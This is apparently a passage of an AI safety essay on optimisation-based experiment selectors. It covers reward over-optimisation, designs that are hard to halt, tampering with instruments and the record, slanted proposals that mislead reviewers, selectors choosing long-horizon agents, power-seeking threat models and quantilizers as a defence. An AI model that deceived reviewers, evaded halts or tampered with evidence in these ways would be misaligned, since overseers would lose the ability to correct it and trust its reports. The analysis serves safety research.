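Average accuracy was a poor guide to which of these would happen. Two linear surrogates built the same way on the support vector machine task overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, yet with 1,000 candidates, one never failed and the other failed every time. Ma and Zhao also prove that a surrogate can have near-perfect overall accuracy and still rank the worst design first. When they deliberately trained a surrogate on poor designs and trusted its ratings without checks, the chosen design had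 a predicted performance of 0.43 and an actual performance of 0.34. It fell short of the best design by 38% of the full range.

In the enzyme laboratory, mistakes of this kind will often do little harm. Someone makes the chosen variant, finds that it fails in the heat, and adds the result to the record. A catastrophe would require the predictor to be wrong about something that does serious harm, either while the experiment is still running or in a way the result doesn't reveal.

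### Over-optimization under best-of-n selection

Search is convenient to study in language models because researchers can vary its strength by drawing more answers. In the standard experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The team trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, selected answers by a proxy's score, and then checked those answers with the gold model.

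As the search became stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the team could predict them.

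If the errors were independent and normal, the true value would never have fallen. A decline means the errors have heavy tails, depend on the true value, or both. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores, which makes dependence the more likely explanation for language models, though they tested other reward models.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true reward can change as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In one test they drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the answers it rated most highly. When these were the top 5%, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than strict best-of-$n$ from around $n = 50$. At that size, 92% of searches include at least one answer from the top 5%,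 so the argmax nearly always picks a wrongly scored answer, even though the proxy is right about 95% of answers.

They also trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers per prompt. In some of these runs, true reward peaked and then declined. *Soft* selection or a smaller $n$ avoided the decline, but choosing the right setting required some access to true rewards.

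*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same weakness outside best-of-$n$, in a search over prompts. One change to the prompt raised the measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the model copy the expected wording. The model was no more precise at identifying defects. The paper also notes that a large error can be harmless. If every design's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, and no amount of search will make the choice worse.

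Averaging several reward models helps because their errors partly cancel, but errors that the models share remain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

### Harms that the score omits

The chosen design can be unsafe even when the selector makes no errors. Suppose the laboratory has put its plastic-eating enzyme into bacteria and wants to know how the bacteria would behave outdoors. The selector correctly estimates that a test in a closed tank would yield 2.5 bits of information and that releasing the bacteria into a lake would yield 3.2. It chooses the release, because expected information gain has no term for what happens to the lake.

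How often the search chooses a harmful design depends on whether harmful designs tend to score well. Suppose one design in 10,000 is harmful, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless designs. If harm is unrelated to how informative a design is, the chosen design is harmful 0.01% of the time, however strong the search. But harmful experiments may be more informative, because larger doses and wider releases produce clearer effects. If their average score is two standard deviations higher, the best of a million designs is harmful about 22% of the time, and the best of a billion about 82%. If harm tends to ruin the data instead, stronger search makes a harmful choice less likely.

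*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify that reward with an astronomical number of bits. The paper also proves that an imperfect reward can produce better results than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The first result concerns the limit of capability, and it does not establish how close a selector with a fixed list of enzymes comes to that limit.

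### Designs that are hard to halt

Some features of a design raise the score because they make the experiment more likely to finish. Suppose two protocols each yield 4 bits if completed and nothing if reviewers halt them. Reviewers halt the ordinary one 10% of the time and the other, which is hard to halt, 1% of the time. Their scores are

$$0.90 \times 4 = 3.60 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99 \times 4 = 3.96$$

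The selector returns the hard-to-halt protocol, and would do so even if completing that protocol yielded only 3.64 bits. The protocol may be hard to halt because it mixes its reagents irreversibly in the first minute, or because it runs overnight when nobody is there.

The selector has an incentive to avoid a halt even when $\gamma$ is zero, because the reviewers' decision affects the present score. This resembles self-preservation, but the selector gains nothing in later rounds.

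The laboratory could instead score each protocol as if nobody would halt it. Both protocols would then score 4, and being hard to halt would bring no advantage. But this would also remove a useful penalty on alarming protocols. One that reviewers would halt nine times in ten scores 0.4 under the original rule and 4 under the new one.

Designers cannot list all such features in advance, as experiments with evolved hardware have shown. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary search to configure a 10-by-10 corner of a programmable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Each candidate circuit was scored by testing it on the chip itself. After thousands of generations, the search produced a working circuit with no clock. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them damaged performance, so the circuit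 was apparently using physical interactions that a digital designer would ignore. It also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One of their circuits, described in *The Evolved Radio*, instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The score was accurate under the researchers' test conditions, but it did not measure whether the circuit would work elsewhere.

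These searches tested each circuit physically, so any effect in the room could influence the score. An experiment selector works from forecasts, so it can select only for effects that its predictor models. A better predictor therefore makes the scores more accurate but also gives the search more physical effects to use.

### When the score is information

Expected information gain has bounded errors, which is an advantage over the scores in these studies. With sixteen equally likely theories, it can never exceed 4 bits. But overestimated designs can still fill the top of the ranking. If one design in a million really yields 3.9 bits and one in 10,000 only appears to, then about 1% of the designs that appear to yield 3.9 bits actually do.

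The most likely source of such errors is misjudged noise. Suppose many tests could distinguish the loop theory of the enzyme's failure from the core theory. All are right 75% of the time, but the predictor's estimates of their accuracy vary. The argmax returns the test with the highest estimated accuracy, perhaps 99%. The laboratory then expects 0.92 bits of information from a test that provides 0.19 on average.

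The mistake then carries into the record as results are added. After two results that both favour the loop theory, the selector calculates odds of 9,801 to 1 for it, when the true odds are 9 to 1. By the selector's own measure, nearly all the uncertainty is gone, so the experiments look successful. The laboratory can catch the error by repeating tests, because two independent runs of a 99% test disagree about 2% of the time, while runs of a 75% test disagree 37.5% of the time. But the selector is unlikely to propose those repeats, since it calculates that little uncertainty remains.

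A more worrying possibility is that the design tampers with the source of the information. If a protocol overwrites the instrument's log so that it always favours the loop theory, an accurate predictor forecasts the same log whichever theory is true, and the expected information gain is zero. Forgery raises the score only if the predictor, or the network that estimates information gain, treats the forged log as ordinary evidence. Training a generator on that network's output could lead it to designs that cause this error.

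Other kinds of tampering score well even with an accurate predictor. If a rival company already knows why the enzyme fails, a protocol that breaks into its servers could yield almost the full 1 bit. An experiment can also answer a question by changing the system being studied. If the laboratory wants to know which of two bacterial strains will dominate a lake next year, poisoning one of them makes the answer nearly certain.

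Bengio and colleagues propose ruling tampering out of scope and keeping the AI's own computations outside the world it reasons about. This works well against designs that interfere with the selector's computer because it removes a reason to tamper, but it doesn't prevent tampering as a side effect. Suppose a protocol yields 1.0 bit honestly and also plants code that makes the record show 4. In the hypothetical world, the protocol can't affect the computer, so it scores 1.0 and loses to an honest protocol that yields 1.2. But if its honest part yielded 1.3 bits, the selector would return it, and the real computer would run the planted code.

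The hypothetical can also conflict with the facts. A protocol that cuts the building's power will affect the computer, so the question of what would happen if the computer were unaffected may be nearly contradictory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training does not determine how a predictor answers contradictory questions, and they propose rejecting them.

Instruments, samples, staff and other companies' servers lie outside the AI's computations, so somebody has to define tampering with them in order to exclude it. Experiments normally change the thing they study. The stiffened-loop test alters the protein, just as poison alters the lake, and the formula for information gain doesn't distinguish legitimate intervention from tampering. The exclusion also has to be very reliable, because the argmax will return a tampering design that gets past it and outscores the other designs. If 1,000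 of a million designs tamper and a check has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

### Are highly optimised designs dangerous in themselves?

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that strongly optimized answers are often dangerous, even if the system that produces them wants nothing. It imagines a language model with no memory, long-term plans or goals of its own. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that repeatedly queries the model for ideas and for code to carry them out, then runs the code. If the user ran the program, it might grow into a self-improving agent. The model wrote the program because it was a very good answer to the question, without wanting to create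 an agent.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the same concern about LawZero's proposal. A system without goals, asked how to cure cancer, might describe a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. If its design space allowed it, a selector could similarly choose "Let an autonomous research agent run the laboratory for a month", and it could be correct that this protocol has the highest expected information gain.

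One reader of the tiger essay objected that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless, and that the danger lies in the process of optimising. Measuring a piece of wood to within the width of an atom might require dangerous capabilities, but the output would be a number on paper. The essay's author answered that the number is safe because its domain leaves so little room for anything else, whereas the shortest program that would get the measurement made could act on the world in many ways. The author thought even a baseball would be dangerous if someone optimised it far enough for speed.

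The reader then offered a broader argument for the author's side, and the author agreed with it. Human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air and the virulence of viruses, staying within narrow limits. Pushing any one quantity to an extreme will probably disturb others, so a world that still looks normal is one that nobody has optimised very hard.

This argument assumes that the search can change those other conditions. The enzyme selector uses its 86 bits of search only to choose the amino acids at 20 positions in one protein. The best variant might be toxic or persist in rivers, and a predictor of heat tolerance would not detect either problem. But a protein cannot hire staff or copy itself to another computer. Eleven characters of program code, at eight bits each, contain about as many bits, and on a machine with network access they could start something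 much larger. The number of bits alone therefore can't show how dangerous a choice is.

The experiments on over-optimization don't settle the dispute either. In them, strong search mostly produced poor answers and overrated designs, with no sign of catastrophe, but the designs it could choose from were texts, model settings and small networks that could do little harm. The results support the claim that search exploits errors in the score. For search to choose a catastrophic design, the design space must also contain such designs, and the score must rank some of them near the top.

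The essay does acknowledge that systems that are not agents have an advantage. In its example, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, and the model does not try to change the user's mind. An agent with the goal of getting the program run would make refusal harder. Similarly, once a myopic selector has returned a design, it has no goal of getting the laboratory to use it. But if the score counts a rejected experiment as worth nothing, the search may already have favoured designs that people are likely to accept.

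## Which routes to catastrophe each property blocks

A myopic objective protects against a catastrophe only if the catastrophe depends on a cross-round incentive. Weaker search protects against a catastrophe if the designs that cause it are rare. Suppose one design in a million would do serious harm and would also outscore all the harmless ones. A selector that compares 16 random designs has a 0.0016% chance of returning such a design, and one that compares a million has a 63% chance. If one design in ten were like this, the selector that compares 16 would have an 81% chance of returning a harmful design, and a random choice would have a 10% chance.

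The table applies both tests to nine routes. It assumes that the selector maximises its written score and that nothing has restored its cross-round incentives.

| Route | Needs a cross-round incentive? | Needs strong search within a round? | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selector resists shutdown or replacement | Yes | No | Myopia |
| It gathers resources over many rounds | Yes, if it does so on purpose | No | Myopia, except for by-products |
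| It behaves well early to be trusted later | Yes | Yes, to find the harmful design at the end | Both |
| The chosen experiment does harm when run | No | Yes, if harmful experiments are rare | Weaker search |
| The chosen artifact does harm once made | No | Yes, if harmful artifacts are rare | Weaker search |
| The chosen artifact is a long-horizon agent | No | Only if capable agents are hard to find | Weaker search, sometimes |
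| The proposal misleads its reviewer in the same round | No | Only for subtle deception | Weaker search, in part |
| An operator asks for harm | No | Only if the harm takes a difficult design | Neither, reliably |
| Many small harms add up over rounds | No | No | Neither |

### Shutdown, resources and trust

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that short-sighted systems are less likely to seek power. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand how power would help those plans. A long horizon gives such a system much more time to gain and use power than a myopic one has. It can also justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well in order to be deployed. Carlsmith adds that a myopic system is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it, whereas a far-sighted one may want to keep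 it for a very long time.

Weaker search is no substitute for a myopic objective here, because simple designs can serve long-term aims. In an earlier example, a showy design kept the enzyme laboratory's selector in service but yielded 0.4 bits less information. If a tenth of all designs are showy enough to impress the funders, a list of 16 will probably include at least one, and a far-sighted selector can pick it.

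Myopia blocks deliberate resource gathering, but a myopic selector can still acquire resources as by-products of informative experiments. If 30% of the most informative designs leave lasting equipment behind, the selector will acquire equipment in about 15 of its first 50 rounds. Because the selector has no incentive to keep it, the laboratory can correct the build-up by occasionally giving the equipment away.

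Carlsmith thinks myopia might well help but sees two problems with relying on it. People and institutions have long-term aims, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, so there will be demand for systems that pursue those aims directly. Training may also fail to produce myopia, especially on tasks with many steps. But he notes that myopia is a coarse property, which may make it easier to produce and check than a detailed set of values.

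### Harmful experiments and artifacts

An experiment can do harm while it runs, as in the earlier example of releasing bacteria into a lake. An artifact such as an enzyme or a program can also do harm long after the round ends, because people may copy it and use it elsewhere. A selector whose objective covers only the current round can still choose either one.

A demonstration published in 2022 showed how little may separate a useful design system from a harmful one. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, was asked to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Drug designers normally use toxicity data to avoid harmful molecules. Two of the company's scientists, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina, used their software to look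 for such molecules instead, and it generated them easily.

The software did no long-term planning here. The example also shows why a reversed preference is worse than a missing one. If toxicity is unrelated to how well a molecule treats a disease, selecting by a score that ignores toxicity will yield a dangerous molecule no more often than choosing at random, whereas selecting by a score that rewards toxicity will yield one almost every time. In the second case, more search will make the problem worse.

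Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, was not alarmed by the demonstration, calling the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and noting that the world already has enough such agents. This is a fair objection to claims about how much danger the software adds, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a design search with no horizon can be turned towards harm. The demonstration also took place only on a computer, and the molecules would have to be made before they could poison anyone.

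Turning a chosen design into a physical one is becoming routine, at least for proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target proteins. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound their targets, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test, so the 10.9% doesn't measure GPT-6.2 alone. In a second round, the model redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

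These tests measured binding, not harm. Their low first-round success rate suggests that a design that has to work the first time will usually fail, which limits some catastrophes and some cures. But a laboratory can try more than one design. If each has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, 20 designs have a 90% chance of including at least one that binds.

### When the best design is a long-horizon agent

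A myopic selector can choose an experiment that creates a non-myopic agent. This could plausibly happen in the research that Bengio and colleagues propose, which would use the Scientist AI to help find out whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent. They ask whether experiments could decide between the competing hypotheses. They would rather use a predictor they trust for this work, because an untrusted agent might propose code with hidden back doors. But if someone used that predictor to select experiments by expected information gain, the most informative experiment might be to train a superintelligent agent and watch it.

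For example, suppose the agents produced by a training method either accept correction or resist it, and the two theories are equally likely. A study of small models would identify the true theory 75% of the time, for an expected information gain of 0.19 bits. Training a full-sized agent and observing it for a month would identify the true theory 95% of the time, for a gain of 0.71 bits, so the selector chooses that experiment. The selector's discount factor of zero does not apply to the agent, which may be planning years ahead.

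For this to happen, the design space has to contain the agent. The space of enzyme variants doesn't, but a space of programs or written protocols could. The predictor also has to be unsure how the agent will behave, as another way of writing expected information gain makes clear:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y \mid x, h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid x, h, \theta)]\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result, so the score cannot exceed it. An agent whose behaviour the predictor could already forecast would score close to zero. A search for information will therefore tend to favour agents that nobody can yet predict, as long as their behaviour depends on which theory is true and not just on chance.

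The behaviour that distinguishes the two theories must also appear before the round ends. If the agent would behave well for its first month under either theory, observing it for a month would not show which theory is right, and an accurate predictor would score the experiment near zero.

Finally, the experiment has to survive whatever protections the laboratory has put in place. If a blocked experiment counts for nothing and the small-model study is sure to go ahead, the full-sized agent wins whenever its chance of approval is above $0.19/0.71$, or about 26%. The laboratory could instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$, measured in bits, multiplied by the predicted probability $p$ of serious harm. The full-sized agent would then win, assuming the small-model study is harmless, if

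$$0.71 - \lambda p > 0.19$$

With a 1% chance of serious harm, the penalty would have to exceed about 52 bits to change the choice.

The uncertainty that makes this experiment attractive should also make it easier to block. If the predictor assigns a 50% probability to the theory that the agent resists correction, and resistance would lead to serious harm in one month out of 20, the predicted risk is at least 2.5%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would then reject the experiment. This helps only if the predictor is honest and includes the relevant harms in its estimate.

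The selector can also choose an agent as a research tool, even when the research has nothing to do with AI, as in the earlier example of an autonomous agent that runs the laboratory for a month. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers. The predictor supplies the capability and the added code is only a few lines long, so finding this design takes little search. If capable agents are already available, even a list of 16 protocols might include one, and weakening the search would not block this route.

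Suppose that the laboratory scores agents on the information they gather in a month, and that the winning agent gives day 30 at least half the weight of day 0. Its daily discount factor must then be at least about 0.977. Because exponential discounting has no cut-off, at least half of the total weight in this agent's objective falls after the month ends.

An agent that cared only about the month would score at least as well as a far-sighted one, because it would put no effort into later plans. An exact search over every possible agent would therefore slightly favor the month-long horizon. But a far-sighted agent that knew about the test could also spend the whole month gathering information so that it would be kept on afterwards. The two agents would then score the same, and the selector would have no basis for choosing the safer one.

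Carlsmith sets aside the case of one AI system building another. If the new system is misaligned for reasons unrelated to the first system's objectives, he wouldn't call this a failure of the first system's alignment, though he allows that it may be a problem more generally. The distinction makes little practical difference to the laboratory, because the new agent could still resist shutdown, gather resources and behave well to gain trust. The theorem about myopic objectives covers the selector but not what it chose.

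### Proposals that mislead a reviewer

Deception can raise the score within a single round if the score depends on approval. Suppose a design includes the written description that reviewers read, and its protocol yields 4 bits if they approve it and nothing otherwise. Reviewers approve the protocol 60% of the time with an honest description and 90% of the time with a slanted one, so the expected scores are 2.4 and 3.6 bits. The selector returns the design with the slanted description because it scores higher, which is also why it returned the hard-to-halt protocol.

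In this case, myopia can even remove a reason for honesty. Suppose reviewers have a 20% chance of noticing the slant, and that if they do, their distrust will make the selector lose 1 bit in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss totals 9 bits, so the expected loss from slanting is 1.8 bits. The gain is only 1.2 bits, so a far-sighted selector would stay honest. A myopic selector ignores the later loss and slants every proposal, but reviewers will then catch it after five rounds on average. A far-sighted deceiver would wait until deception was worth the risk.

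Weaker search makes it harder to find wording that fools an expert, but crude deception takes little search. Carlsmith cites a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. Ratings are a good guide to behaviour only while reviewers can follow what the system is doing.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) raises a similar worry about BoMAI, the boxed myopic agent, which might consider tricking its operator into starting some process after leaving the room. BoMAI would expect to gain from this only if its model of its reward were mistaken. An experiment selector would have a reason to trick its operator even without such a mistake, because its design can run and earn a score only if it is approved.

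The laboratory can reduce the problem by having someone else describe the protocol, so that the selector doesn't choose the wording. However, the protocol itself can look more harmless than it is, and a search over protocols can favour ones that do.

### Operators who ask for harm

A myopic objective offers no protection against an operator who wants a harmful design, because the operator chooses the score and can supply any long-term plan by calling the selector again each round. Weaker search limits how good a design the operator can get, but it limits everyone else equally, and it doesn't prevent harm that requires only an ordinary design.

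Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the Scientist AI to design weapons or write propaganda for large-scale manipulation. Their guardrail would also screen for misuse, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

Developers already use barriers that have nothing to do with horizon or search. One is to restrict who can use a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a life-science research model available only to eligible organisations, through what the company calls a trusted-access programme. Another is to make the model refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of OpenAI's model rarely refused one set of harmful biology requests when tested without its usual separate filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant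 that refused them all. Variants with the full production safeguards refused them throughout.

The same selector can have strong or weak barriers to misuse. Its safety against misuse therefore depends more on who can use it and what it will refuse than on its objective.

### Small harms that add up

If each experiment had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a guardrail that blocks designs with a risk above one in 1,000 would pass every experiment. But after 10,000 rounds, the chance of at least one accident would be 63%. A laboratory that ran 20 rounds a day would complete 10,000 rounds in 500 days, and a hundred such laboratories would together complete them in five.

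Neither a short horizon nor weaker search helps prevent accidents, because accidents don't depend on a plan and a random choice of experiment would be just as risky. The same is true of gradual damage. For example, if traces of a long-lasting enzyme reach a river after every test, each trace may be harmless on its own but they can cause harm as they build up.

A far-sighted selector might have some reason to hold back if the damage would eventually close the laboratory and lower its later scores. A myopic selector has no such reason, so somebody else has to keep a running total of the risk across rounds and stop the experiments when it reaches a limit. Limiting the risk of each round separately can't do this, however strict the review.

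### Long and short horizons, weak and strong search

Carlsmith worries most about the combination of a long horizon and strong search. Such a selector has a reason to take almost every route in the table, and it can find designs that are informative now, seem ordinary to reviewers and also secure an advantage for later.

A selector with a long horizon and weak search is safer in any one round but can still be dangerous over many. If it picks from 16 designs, it has 4 bits of search per round, or 400 bits over 100 rounds. If its forecasts are good enough, it can use all 400 bits to favour the same long-term result. It can't find an ingenious plan in a single round, but it can repeatedly choose the design that leaves it slightly better placed to reach that result.

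With a short horizon and strong search, the selector's choices don't build towards anything across rounds, but any single choice may contain 86 bits of search or more. The main dangers are harmful experiments and artifacts, misleading proposals and agents. A short horizon with weak search leaves the fewest routes open: misuse, accumulated harm, bad luck and any dangerous option that is easy to find. It also gives up the most scientific value, since a weaker search finds less informative experiments.

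People disagree about how much safer a strong search becomes when its horizon is short. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents the pessimistic side through a conversation. One speaker says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that makes decisions. On this view, an oracle that only outputs plans has much the same problem as an agent, because it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the deadly ones.

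*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives an argument for this based on random plans. It considers all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a whole human brain on a computer at high speed, with each plan weighted according to its length. The essay argues that carrying out one of these plans at random would very probably kill everyone, because succeeding at something so hard usually requires acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.

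A comment on the essay objects to similar reasoning about neural networks, because training favours simple networks and doesn't sample evenly from all those that perform well. The argument about plans partly allows for this, since it already weights them by length. A more serious problem is that the argument also seems to imply that chess programs would kill people, since winning at chess takes a search through actions and their consequences. Chess programs don't kill anyone, because their plans consist entirely of legal chess moves.

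How strong the pessimistic argument is therefore depends on the design space, as it did for the tiger essay. Carlsmith's argument concerns a different danger, a system that works to gain and keep power. A short horizon makes this less likely, but he notes that an extremely capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time, and that a time limit that is safe today may stop being safe as systems learn to do more within it.

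### Noticing a harm and stopping it

Carlsmith distinguishes passive damage from damage by an adversary. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup, whereas a far-sighted system that has gained power may work to keep people from taking it back. When a myopic selector's design goes wrong, the selector has no reason to hide the failure afterwards or defend the design. The result goes into the record, and the laboratory can choose differently in the next round. This advantage probably makes most single-round harms easier to notice once they have happened.

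A catastrophe caused by a single design isn't necessarily easier to prevent than one caused by a plan that takes several rounds. Reviewers get one chance to stop a design that does all its harm at once, but five chances to stop a five-round plan. If each review has an independent 30% chance of finding the problem, reviewers stop the single design 30% of the time and the five-round plan 83% of the time. But if each step of the plan looks almost normal, so that each review of it has only a 5% chance of finding the problem, they stop the plan only 23% of the time, and the single design is slightly easier to catch.

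Speed also matters, because fast harm may leave people no time to respond even if everyone sees it. A contamination that doubles every day will grow 128-fold between weekly inspections, while one that doubles every 30 days will grow by about 18%. Slow harm gives people time to respond if someone is measuring it.

A choice made in one round can do harm over many years. If an enzyme passes the laboratory's heat-tolerance test, the laboratory will record a success even if the enzyme later builds up in rivers. Nobody has measured the damage, though the selector isn't hiding anything. When the artifact is a long-horizon agent, unmeasured harm can combine with deception. The reviewers get one chance to reject the agent before anyone builds it, and after that the agent may have its own reasons to avoid correction.

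## Ways to weaken the search, and what they cost

A laboratory can weaken a selector's search by giving it a short list of designs, but this excludes most of the design space. It could instead replace the argmax with a quantilizer or proportional sampling, make each step smaller, or put a harm filter in front of the argmax. These methods come with a guarantee and may keep more of the benefit.

### Quantilizers

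Jessica Taylor devised the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It starts from a base distribution, a source of designs people already trust, such as the experiments human scientists would propose. It ranks these designs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

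Let $b(x)$ be the probability of design $x$ under the base distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Designs outside the top fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside it keep their relative probabilities, which the quantilizer divides by $q$ so that they add up to 1. No design's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of $1/q$. If $c(x)$ is the harm that a design does, and harm is never negative, then

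$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{b(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x b(x)\,c(x)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by $q$. Suppose harm is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and one in $10^9$ designs from the base distribution causes a catastrophe. With $q = 10^{-6}$, which applies about 20 bits of search, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's designs causes one.

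The bound holds even if all the harmful designs are at the top of the ranking, and nobody has to know which designs are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. An argmax, however, returns the rotten apple every time if that apple has the highest score.

A quantilizer also gets the highest expected score of any method with this guarantee. A method that gave some design $x$ a probability above $b(x)/q$ would break the bound if $x$ were the only harmful design. The best method therefore gives the highest-scoring designs as much probability as the bound allows, which is what a quantilizer does. Drawing a million designs and keeping the best satisfies the same bound as $q = 10^{-6}$, since each draw has probability $b(x)$ of producing $x$. If scores are normally distributed, the best of a million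 draws averages 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, and the quantilizer averages 4.95.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards for as long as possible, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. Two people recorded 3,835 attempts, and the quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forwards and fell over. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ hopped much better than both that agent and a network that imitated all the attempts.

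In the other two games, a car on a hill and a pinball table, quantilizers also beat the ordinary agents but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game. Carey's results support the claim that a limited search avoids some of the damage from a bad score, but they don't show that it reliably improves on ordinary human behaviour.

Carey also shows that the guarantee on overall performance fails if a score can understate a design's true worth without limit. Suppose ordinary experiments do, on average, one unit of unmeasured harm and one unit of unmeasured good, so people consider them acceptable. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the harm could grow a millionfold, and the good might not grow with it. MIRI acknowledges this weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

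### Where a trusted distribution would come from

The example assumed that the base distribution causes a catastrophe once in $10^9$ times, but somebody would have to establish that. If a laboratory has run a million ordinary experiments without a catastrophe, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about three in a million. Dividing by $q = 10^{-6}$ gives a limit of 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To support a rate of $10^{-9}$ from a track record alone, the laboratory would need about three billion experiments without a catastrophe. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the error in the score and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

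For the enzyme, the laboratory could use random variants of a harmless protein as its base distribution and argue from biochemistry that nearly all of them do nothing dangerous. This is harder for research protocols and programs, because random ones are useless and nobody can write down the distribution of sensible ones.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human writing and asking it what a good person would do to accomplish the task. This might work for tasks that people already do well. But the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. A smaller $q$ also selects less likely outputs, which could include those of a deceptive AI posing as a good scientist. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that it is fairer to compare a quantilizer with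 a maximiser, and that the main worry is whether the training distribution is safe.

Imitation is least reliable in new situations, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a theoretical problem there. The paper studies agents that maximise a reward while limiting their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model of trusted humans, a method it describes as closely related to quantilization. A careful model of those humans must give some weight to the hypothesis that they will behave normally until some unprecedented event and then start maximising the reward. Past behaviour cannot count against this hypothesis because the event has never happened. The weight given to it depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward, however safe the humans are.

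By the same reasoning, if that description takes 20 bits, the model gives the hypothesis a weight of about one in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 10^{-6}$ could then act on it almost every time. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with such a limit and found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results.

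One proposal is an imitator that requests help when it is uncertain what the humans it imitates would do, though nobody has a practical version. In a laboratory, it would probably request help most often with the experiments people most wanted from the selector, because nobody has tried those.

MIRI argues that a quantilizer would also be less likely to hand its work to a maximiser, if the base distribution gives that action a very low probability. This would reduce the risk that a selector chooses to create an agent. But the protection would be weaker if scientists already give much of their work to AI agents, because doing so would then be common in the base distribution too.

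### Sampling in proportion to the score

Proportional sampling needs no model of human behaviour. It gives each design a probability in proportion to its score, which is what a GFlowNet learns to do. With $N$ designs and an average score of $\bar{s}$, the probability of design $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{s(x)}{\sum_{x'} s(x')} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{s(x)}{\bar{s}}$$

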